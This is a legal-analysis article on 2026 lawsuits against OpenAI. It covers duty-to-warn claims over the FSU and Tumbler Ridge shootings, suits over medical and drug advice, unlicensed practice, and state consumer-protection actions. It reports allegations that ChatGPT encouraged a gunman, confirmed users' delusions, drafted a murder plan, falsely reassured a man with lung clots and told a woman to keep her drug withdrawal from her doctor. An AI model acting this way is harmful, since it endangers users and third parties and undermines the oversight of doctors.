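In American law, people generally have no duty to control what others do or to warn possible victims. Someone who overhears a stranger in a bar threatening to hurt his brother has no legal duty to tell anyone. Courts make exceptions for defendants who helped create the danger, like the radio station in *Weirum*, who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, or who have taken on the job of protecting people. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who sexually abused young athletes, the Supreme Court of California held that a plaintiff must first establish such an exception. Showing that the harm was foreseeable is not enough.

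OpenAI relies on the general rule in the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan. Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman who survived her injuries, filed her own federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in the summer of 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). As of early December, the court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360 reported that the company denied in the motion that it could have known the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn.

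OpenAI's lack of knowledge is a good defense against the claim that it should have reported the gunman, but a weaker one against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him, because a company can carelessly design a product that encourages violence without knowing who will use it. Florida law also treats the two claims differently. Its courts impose a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, which is roughly the approach Conway took in *Garcia*. But in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to hold even a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a patient's victim, though the state has since required psychiatrists to report certain threats to the police.

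Florida's attorney general was also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI by June 2026, according to Rinkerman. It is separate from the state's civil suit, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A prosecution over the shooting would be much harder to win than Joshi's suit. Florida treats someone who helps or encourages a crime as guilty of it, but prosecutors must normally prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the helper intended the crime to happen. They would have to prove that someone at OpenAI had that intent, since the law does not recognize a chatbot as having any. A charge based on extreme carelessness would not require proof of that intent, but prosecutors would still have to show that someone at the company recklessly ignored a danger to human life.

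### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and employees reviewed it. They closed the account over conversations about gun violence but did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

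OpenAI gave its explanation in a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister two weeks later (O'Leary, 2026). The company's threshold for telling the police was "credible and imminent planning" of violence, and it did not think her conversations met it. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the reviewers thought the threat was credible and someone above them decided it was not imminent. The shooting was eight months away, so that decision might have been correct on a narrow reading of "imminent". The reviewers' messages to their managers, which the plaintiffs could obtain in discovery, would show what the reviewers thought.

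Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. In a claim filed in Canada, one victim's family alleges that Van Rootselaar used the account to continue planning scenarios that included a mass-casualty attack, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT*.

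That family sued in British Columbia in March 2026. Seven others sued in federal court in San Francisco, and 30 staff members and students did the same in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province itself sued later that month. By November 19, the federal court had 41 suits.

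OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws. The families replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. The families also have a strong financial reason to keep the cases there. According to McIntyre, they told the court that some of them might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules.

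In another motion on November 18, OpenAI argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley appears not to have decided either point, but on December 3 she ordered most of the shooter's chat logs to be released on December 8, withholding conversations about making weapons. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as calling ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental-health problems a "central issue" in the cases. The plaintiffs therefore have two theories: that OpenAI should have called the police, and that ChatGPT's replies made the shooter more dangerous. The second theory doesn't require an exception for special relationships, but it is more vulnerable to the free-speech defense.

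O'Leary's letter also states that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 under its current rules, which allow for the possibility that a user is about to attack without having told ChatGPT the target, method and date. Federal courts don't normally let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, since that would punish companies for becoming safer. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". If OpenAI adopted the new criteria before February 10, that rule of evidence would not protect it, and the families could ask why nobody had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's government asked for this kind of review in March, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the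 past year.

### The therapist's exception

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a therapist whose patient has threatened someone. The comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, who released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

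The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect other people. If a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. California's legislature later limited the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states with a mandatory duty of this kind and 17 that permit therapists to warn but don't require it.

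OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the court created the duty before the legislature wrote a statute about licensed therapists, and it could extend the same reasoning to a new relationship. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some of its users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI can cite *Nally* in response, in which the court held that pastors had no therapist's duty even to a man they had counseled in person.

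Lior points out that a duty to warn would conflict less with AI companies' other obligations than with therapists', because therapists promise strict confidentiality and AI companies promise less. But she doubts that the people who review flagged chats can predict violence, which trained therapists find difficult even with a patient in the room. Her doubt seems more important, because *Tarasoff* holds therapists to the standards of their profession, and no such standards exist for a chatbot company's reviewers.

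The need for an identifiable victim is another obstacle in the Tumbler Ridge cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a boy from custody who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood but hadn't named one. He killed a child within a day. The Supreme Court of California ruled that the county had no duty to warn the police, the neighbors or the boy's mother, partly because a general warning would have protected nobody in particular. OpenAI can argue that a teenager who writes about shootings without naming a school poses the same problem. The families might answer that one call to the local police could have led officers to a particular house, without a warning to a whole neighborhood.

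Adams's case has nearly the opposite weakness, because Soelberg's delusions centered on one identifiable person but the published conversations contain no threat against her. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If the allegation is accurate, this case fits *Tarasoff* more closely than the others do, except that perhaps no one at OpenAI read the conversation.

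### Whether monitoring creates a duty

A company that scans conversations for violence might also acquire a duty by doing so. The law of negligent undertaking, which Michael Lines invokes over his own injuries, also covers third parties, but only if the defendant's carelessness increased the danger, someone relied on the protection, or the defendant had taken over a duty that another person owed to the victim.

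These conditions are hard to meet in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The families did not know that OpenAI had flagged anyone, so they could not have relied on OpenAI to act. Neither the school nor the police had handed over a duty to OpenAI. The plaintiffs would probably have to argue that closing the account increased the danger, perhaps because Van Rootselaar moved to a second account that OpenAI wasn't watching. But Van Rootselaar could also have kept talking to ChatGPT if OpenAI had never closed the first account. In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), the Supreme Court of California held that stopping to help an injured motorist did not by itself give highway patrol officers a duty to investigate the accident for her.

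Scanning matters more for what the company learns from it. OpenAI can't plausibly claim it didn't know about a user after its employees read her messages and banned her. An automatic flag that no employee has reviewed is weaker evidence of knowledge, because software may flag a crime novel or a history essay. Lior regards the Tumbler Ridge case as relatively straightforward because software flagged the account and people then reviewed it. She would limit any duty to conversations that a company's systems have already identified as dangerous.

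Even that narrow duty could lead companies to monitor less so that they avoid learning anything that would make them liable, a worry Fortune (2026) also raises. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense now that the danger is well known. Companies also have their own reasons to keep scanning, such as enforcing their usage rules. They are more likely to keep scanning but send fewer flagged accounts to human reviewers, because the reviewers' knowledge would be hardest to deny in court. If the duty applied only after human review, sending fewer accounts to reviewers would also mean that it applied less often.

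### The user's crime as a cause

If a court finds a duty, OpenAI can still argue that the killer's decision broke the causal chain. Someone else's crime usually breaks the chain if the defendant had no reason to expect it, but not if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability by arguing that the stranger chose to steal.

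The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are in a better position on this test than Adams's estate. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar under its rules against violent activities, so it would struggle to call violence unforeseeable. Soelberg's published conversations were about his belief that he was being persecuted, and most people with delusions never attack anybody. His mother's estate can reply that a man who believes someone is poisoning him may well try to stop that person, and that ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed that belief.

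The Tumbler Ridge families would also have to prove that a report would have prevented the shooting. Police would have received it about eight months before the attack. They might have searched the house or arranged psychiatric care, or they might have concluded that the shooter seemed rational, as the campus police did with Poddar. Evidence of how Canadian police handled similar reports in 2025 would be more useful than the chat logs.

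A jury that holds OpenAI liable can still put most of the blame on the killer. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75% of the fault for an attack outside a bar to the attacker and 20% to the bar, which had provided too little security. The appeals court let that division reduce what the bar owed, even though the attacker had acted deliberately. A similar division in Adams's case would greatly reduce what OpenAI owed for her suffering, and her son's estate would be responsible for most of the rest.

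### False alarms and privacy

A duty to report users would produce many mistaken reports, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users reveal plans for a serious attack each year. Software flags 900 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the other users, which makes about 90,000 false alarms. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms but also a third of the 900 real threats. The company would send the police about 600 correct reports and 900 mistaken ones.

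Now suppose the company relaxes its threshold, as OpenAI says it has done. The reviewers pass on 800 of the 900 real threats but dismiss only 95% of the false alarms, so the company reports 4,500 innocent users. It has identified another 200 dangerous users but made 3,600 additional mistaken reports, or 18 for each dangerous user. If the police stop a quarter of the 200, they prevent 50 attacks, with 72 additional mistaken reports for each one.

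Many people would accept that exchange if a mistaken report led only to a phone call. They might not if it sent armed officers to the home of someone in a mental-health crisis, who could be hurt or killed. The harm from a mistaken report also depends on the country, since a report to the police could endanger a dissident in a way it would not endanger a novelist in Vancouver. A single global threshold for reporting users is therefore hard to defend, even though it would be the easiest for a company to apply.

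A duty to protect outsiders would also reduce other users' privacy. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that frighten them and they never mean to act on, and some would stop if they expected a stranger to read the conversation and call the police. Lior warns that a broad duty could also lead companies to collect evidence for governments, possibly in breach of the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. OpenAI cited privacy in its own defense when it told Corley that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about users' messages, was a reason to keep the shooter's logs sealed. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, providers may voluntarily alert American authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

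A duty to report only when a trained reviewer has judged a threat credible would avoid most of the false alarms. On the plaintiffs' account, it would have covered Van Rootselaar. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police about her, an apology that Eby called "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. The same duty would have done little for Adams unless someone at OpenAI had read her son's conversations and recognized that he was dangerous to her, so her safety depended more on how ChatGPT answered him.

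## Suits over medical and drug advice

Three suits filed against OpenAI in 2026 involve users who asked ChatGPT about drugs or symptoms. None of these users wanted to die or had threatened anyone. A jury may find errors in medical advice easier to judge than flattery, because it can compare ChatGPT's replies with what a competent doctor would have told the same person. But comparing ChatGPT with a doctor exposes a tension in the plaintiffs' argument, which treats it both as a defective product and as an unlicensed doctor.

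### An overdose, blood clots and an epilepsy drug

Sam Nelson, a psychology student, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later asked it about recreational drugs. He died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, aged 19. His parents allege that on his last day ChatGPT suggested a dangerous combination of drugs and did not tell him to get medical help. They say earlier versions had refused such questions. PPC Land reports that they blame OpenAI's instruction to "inform - not influence", under which GPT-4o was not supposed to sound "preachy" about drug use. The instruction has a sensible purpose, since people who expect a lecture may stop asking, but it protects them only if ChatGPT's answers are accurate.

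OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking. It said he had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued in July 2026. His *Complaint* describes years of symptoms that doctors largely dismissed. In October 2024, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider about a numb thigh, but he alleges that such advice became rarer as their conversations grew longer. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It wrote him a recovery plan, advised him to stay in a recliner and appealed to his faith, writing that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". On July 13, 2025, hours after it called the tenderness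 in his groin "not something dangerous", he nearly died from clots in both lungs. His doctors said immobility was the likely cause. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, according to a news report reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, was losing her job and feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her anti-seizure medication. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports her family's allegations that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal, later sped it up, explained her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. In the logs, she raised concerns at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her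 doctors. She died on February 12, 2026, and her parents sued on October 27. OpenAI appears not to have answered their complaint in court by early December. Its position in the two earlier suits, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, would also apply to this one.

No court has tested the claim that the withdrawal contributed to Wan's death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis doctors use when they can find no other cause, and such deaths also happen to people who take their medication. But Wan's parents have stronger statistical evidence than the Raines do. In a 2008 study of more than 33,000 American patients with epilepsy, Edward Faught and colleagues found that the death rate was about 3.3 times as high in periods when patients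 had not collected enough medication to take it as directed. At that ratio, about 70% of the deaths in those periods would not otherwise have occurred, well above the 50% threshold for "more likely than not". The figure may be too high, because people who miss their medication may be at greater risk for other reasons.

OpenAI could also argue that Wan had decided to cut her dose before she asked for help. Her repeated worries weaken that argument, because they suggest that a firm answer might have changed her mind.

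### When wrong information counts as a defect

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the case about the mushroom encyclopedia, is OpenAI's best precedent on bad advice. The court refused to apply strict liability, partly out of concern that people might stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful error, however careful they had been. It rejected the negligence claim too, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in the books it sells.

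Makers of aeronautical charts have fared worse. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a chart was defective after an airliner crashed near Las Vegas. Every figure on the chart was correct, but it showed the approach from above and from the side at different scales, which could mislead a pilot glancing between the two drawings. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a California appeals court allowed strict liability for a chart that omitted the hill a company jet had hit. *Fluor* binds California's trial judges, including Schulman in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, but the mushroom case does not, because a federal court was only predicting what California's courts would do.

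The pastor used ChatGPT's answers to decide what to do next, much as a pilot uses a chart, without working through the evidence himself. But a chart's maker can check it before printing it for every pilot, while ChatGPT wrote its answer about the pastor's groin once, for him, and nobody at OpenAI could have checked it first.

ChatGPT's answer to the pastor was more like the advice of an expert who looks into someone's basket and says the mushrooms are safe to eat than like the encyclopedia. A reader has to compare the book's description with the mushroom in hand, whereas ChatGPT took the pastor's own symptoms and told him what they meant. An expert who does that carelessly can be liable for negligence. The protection for publishers is little help to OpenAI, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, while OpenAI's own product wrote the answer.

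The chart cases fit better when a chatbot makes the same error with many users. If ChatGPT regularly underestimates how serious a certain kind of emergency is, OpenAI can find the error by testing and correct it for everyone, just as a chart publisher can correct a chart that omits a hill.

### Practicing medicine without a license

California prohibits people without a medical license from diagnosing, treating or prescribing for an illness. The pastor says that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practiced medicine, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He uses the licensing law to support a negligence claim. Under a rule called negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of injury they suffered, and the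 violation caused that injury. The defendant must then prove that it took reasonable care.

The pastor has to show that ChatGPT practiced medicine rather than just discussing diseases, as a medical encyclopedia does. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a US Supreme Court case about investment newsletters, Justice Byron White wrote that a person who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment about that client's needs is practicing a profession. The pastor's account fits this description well, because he says he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results and got back a diagnosis and a plan. OpenAI can reply that none of its employees exercised any judgment about him, though California's AB 316 bars it from arguing in its defense that the software acted autonomously.

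Proving that the violation caused the injury is harder. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical license treated a woman who then became paralyzed. New York's highest court held that practicing illegally was not in itself evidence of negligence, because only a lack of skill, not the lack of a license, could have injured her. New York's legislature later changed the rule, and the decision does not bind California's courts, but its reasoning suggests that the pastor will have to show that the advice was bad. He probably can, since groin tenderness in a man who has barely moved for weeks is a recognized warning sign of a clot.

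He also relies on a California law that prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. The law took effect in January 2026, about six months after his embolism, so it probably does not cover his case. It was in force when Wan died, but her parents would need to show that ChatGPT implied a licensed person was advising her, and speaking confidently about medicine may not be enough. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI fits such a law more easily, because the state alleges that a character claimed to hold a medical license. Cooley (2026) reports that the company points to notices in its chats that the characters are not real people.

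California lets some unlicensed people offer treatments, mainly in alternative medicine, if they disclose in writing that they are not licensed physicians. The exemption does not cover anyone who recommends stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed. Even if the exemption applied to software, it would be of little use to OpenAI in Wan's case.

### Nippon Life and legal advice

An insurer has made the same argument about law. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois over its dispute with Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability benefits claim. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's allegation that ChatGPT helped her attack the settlement. She filed 21 motions with its help and later brought a new suit. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abuse of process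 and practicing law without a license. According to Epstein Becker Green, the insurer notes that ChatGPT passed the bar exam but no state has admitted it to practice. The case was still at an early stage in April.

Nippon needs this theory more than the medical plaintiffs do, because its losses were legal costs, and product liability generally covers injuries to people and property. But licensing laws mainly protect clients from bad lawyers, and Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent, not a client. She was also entitled to represent herself, even if she did it badly.

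Texas had a similar dispute in 1999, when a federal judge there banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and leases, as unauthorized practice of law. The legislature quickly exempted software that clearly states it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney", and an appeals court then threw out the ban. A disclaimer much like OpenAI's therefore settled the dispute, but only because the legislature had changed the law.

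### An unlicensed doctor or a defective product

Doctors are liable for harmful mistakes only if they were careless. Strict liability does not apply to services, so each detail that makes ChatGPT look like the pastor's doctor also helps OpenAI argue that it provides a service. The plaintiffs' lawyers use both descriptions. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* calls ChatGPT "a defective AI product" and also quotes a lawyer saying it gave advice "like a medical professional".

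Courts allow plaintiffs to plead conflicting theories, so they don't yet have to choose between calling ChatGPT a product and calling it a service. The two theories also don't have to conflict. A home glucose meter gives each diabetic a personal result, and it is clearly a product even when that result is wrong. But ChatGPT interprets symptoms in words and weighs possible explanations, which is closer to what a doctor does. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects courts to look at each system's features and advises companies to assume for now that AI is both a product and a service.

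Under the professional theory, the plaintiffs would lose the advantages of strict liability but gain a clearer standard, since medical experts could testify about what a careful doctor would have said. Damages may also be higher than in an ordinary malpractice suit, because California caps pain and suffering awards against licensed healthcare providers and OpenAI is not a licensed provider.

### "Not a substitute" and the marketing of health features

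OpenAI's main defense is that it never offered ChatGPT as a replacement for a doctor. The pastor says the only on-screen warning was that ChatGPT could make mistakes and users should check important information. According to his complaint, OpenAI changed its rules in October 2025, after his embolism, to prohibit personalized medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. About two months later, the company launched ChatGPT Health, which it described as supporting medical care rather than replacing it. Quartz (2026) reports that the service encourages users to upload their medical records. Users would have little reason to do that except to get answers about their own health.

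When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model its best yet for health questions and also said that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. These positions do not quite contradict each other, since a patient could use ChatGPT to understand test results and then discuss them with a doctor. But a company that invites personal questions can foresee that some people will act on the answers, especially people whose doctors have not helped them.

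Marketing can also create expectations that a disclaimer does not cancel. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the Supreme Court of California held the maker of a golf-training device liable after the ball hit a 13-year-old boy in the head. The maker had advertised the device as completely safe. OpenAI made no promise as plain as that. The pastor and Nelson can't have relied on ChatGPT Health, because they were injured before it existed. It launched about a month before Wan's death, so the marketing is more relevant to her case if she saw it.

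The conversations are stronger evidence against the disclaimer. If ChatGPT told the pastor he did not need a hospital and advised Wan to keep her plan from her doctor, it discouraged the medical care that OpenAI says ChatGPT does not replace.

The pastor wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse to diagnose or treat anyone and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. Refusing everyone would go too far because it would deny help to people who can't get an appointment or whose doctors have missed something. Requiring ChatGPT to recognize likely emergencies and tell people to go to a hospital would address his injury while restricting other users much less.

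### How well people do with chatbot advice

In a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some used one of three chatbots, including one based on GPT-4o, and the others used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The chatbot users chose the right action less than half the time, no better than the comparison group. But when the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition about 94% of the time. ArentFox Schiff attributes much of the gap to users who left out symptoms and chatbots that did not ask for them.

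Those results are bad for a product sold to the public, but they don't show that chatbots make people worse off than a search engine would. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. People in real pain might describe theirs more fully, or they might panic and describe them less well.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health. They entered 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as whether someone had played down the symptoms. The program recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of the emergencies. False reassurance in the scenario made its recommendation about four times as likely to change. The researchers chose difficult cases, so users probably get bad advice in a smaller share of real emergencies. They did not test how many people would have followed the advice.

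OpenAI has since improved its models, and said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 71% fewer factual errors about health. Greater accuracy would help with questions like Nelson's, where the answer itself was allegedly wrong. It would help less in cases like the Oxford study, where the models had enough medical information to identify most of the conditions but did not get the necessary details from users. ChatGPT allegedly told the pastor not to move around, while a doctor who heard about a tender groin would ask whether he had been moving.

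## State attorneys general and the companies' claims of safety

Florida cites Sam Nelson's overdose and the Oxford study of medical advice in its suit against OpenAI, but its main claims do not require proof that ChatGPT killed anyone. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue a company for misleading the public even if nobody can trace a particular injury to the statement. Under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and leave that person worse off. The evidence therefore starts with what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true.

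This approach avoids several obstacles that the families face. The Act covers both goods and services, so the phrase "the services of their ChatGPT product" in Florida's *Complaint* does not weaken its case. Section 230 does not protect a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. If the wrong is a false claim made to millions of people, it does not matter whether a suicide breaks the causal chain. But bereaved families gain little directly, because civil penalties go to the state.

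### Florida's ten claims

Attorney General James Uthmeier sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in Highlands County. Four of the ten claims rely on the Act. One alleges deception, another concerns one-sided terms of use, and a third alleges unfairness, meaning a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test resembles the risk-benefit test in *Barker*, so OpenAI could respond with evidence of ChatGPT's benefits.

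The fourth claim relies on a federal privacy law that requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT. The state has to prove that OpenAI actually knew it was dealing with children, but the claim doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a slogan. Florida pleaded the claim as a breach of state law and disclaimed any federal claim.

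The other six claims are for negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. Most of them raise again the arguments about causation and products that the Act avoids. The fraud claim looks weak as written, because fraud normally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false, and Florida alleges only that OpenAI knew "or should have known". Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community, and a judge can order the defendant to end it. Courts disagree about whether it applies to ordinary commerce. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids.

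Uthmeier said that OpenAI had ignored internal and external safety warnings, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*. Most of Florida's evidence for this claim comes from former employees and press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article of April 2026. The state may get better evidence in discovery, and other states have been seeking evidence too. A coalition of attorneys general issued a subpoena on June 12, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

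### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states use the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis, particularly to parents, that its product was safe, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that the product was reliable and of collecting children's data.

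The states make similar allegations under different laws. Nebraska invokes two general consumer-protection statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Counting Florida, nine state courts will consider the allegations, and OpenAI could win in some and lose in others.

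All of the eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Preparation began months earlier. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter dated April 29, the Iowa Attorney General's office asked permission to hire a private law firm for an investigation of OpenAI and recommended paying it a contingent fee, which depends on what the state recovers. This lets a small state take on a large company without risking much public money. It also gives the firm a reason to prefer a large payment to a strict court order, although the attorney general is supposed to make that choice.

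### Three statements and what OpenAI allegedly knew

A company can break Florida's Act without meaning to deceive anyone. But the state can collect penalties only if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida compares the company's public statements with warnings it had allegedly received.

OpenAI wrote on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Florida answers that ChatGPT's free version did not verify ages and that parental controls worked only if a family chose to link its accounts. It also cites researchers who posed as teenagers in 2025 and got detailed plans for drug use and extreme diets after a brief warning. The eight states add that OpenAI rated its app for ages 12 or 13 and up. Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence of what the company knew. In that report, OpenAI warned that the model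 might produce content "such as giving advice on committing crimes".

OpenAI replied to the eight states that its age-specific protections were "industry-leading" and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections introduced in August 2026. Florida's description of the free version also omits that OpenAI began using software in January to estimate which users were minors. The researchers' test took place before most of these changes, so it is poor evidence that the LinkedIn post was false. A test of the 2026 version using fake teen accounts would be much better evidence, and either side could run one.

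Florida also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and contrasts it with an email in which Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling advanced AI, told the board that safety came third, after products and research into more capable models. OpenAI announced in 2023 that this team would receive 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Florida alleges that the team got 1% or 2%, mostly on the oldest machines, before OpenAI dissolved it. The two percentages may not be comparable, because the company's total computing power was growing, but dissolving the team within a year makes it hard to argue that OpenAI kept its promise. In response to the state investigations, OpenAI has said that it works every day to bring AI's benefits to people safely.

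The third statement concerns reliability. Florida says that Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and that advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business but didn't mention that it makes mistakes. The state cites a study by European and American broadcasters in which AI assistants made significant errors in 45% of answers about the news. That figure averages four assistants, and Google's Gemini did far worse than the others, so the average overstates ChatGPT's error rate. The study also came out in October 2025, two months after Altman's remark, so it can't show what OpenAI knew at the time.

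ChatGPT's on-screen notice that it can make mistakes is better evidence that OpenAI knew, but OpenAI can cite the same notice to show that it hid nothing. Florida's examples of the resulting harm include court fines against lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. These fines are easier to trace to ChatGPT than a suicide is, but a lawyer who cites a case without looking it up is a poor example of a consumer "acting reasonably".

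### When a claim is too vague to be false

OpenAI will probably argue that much of this is opinion or puffery, the legal term for general boasts that no reasonable buyer would treat as fact. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, because no one could measure whether it was true. Courts don't treat a claim as puffery if it is specific enough to check. In 2015, a federal judge in California let taxi companies sue Uber for advertising the strictest safety standards possible, since customers could take that to mean its rides were measurably safer than a taxi's.

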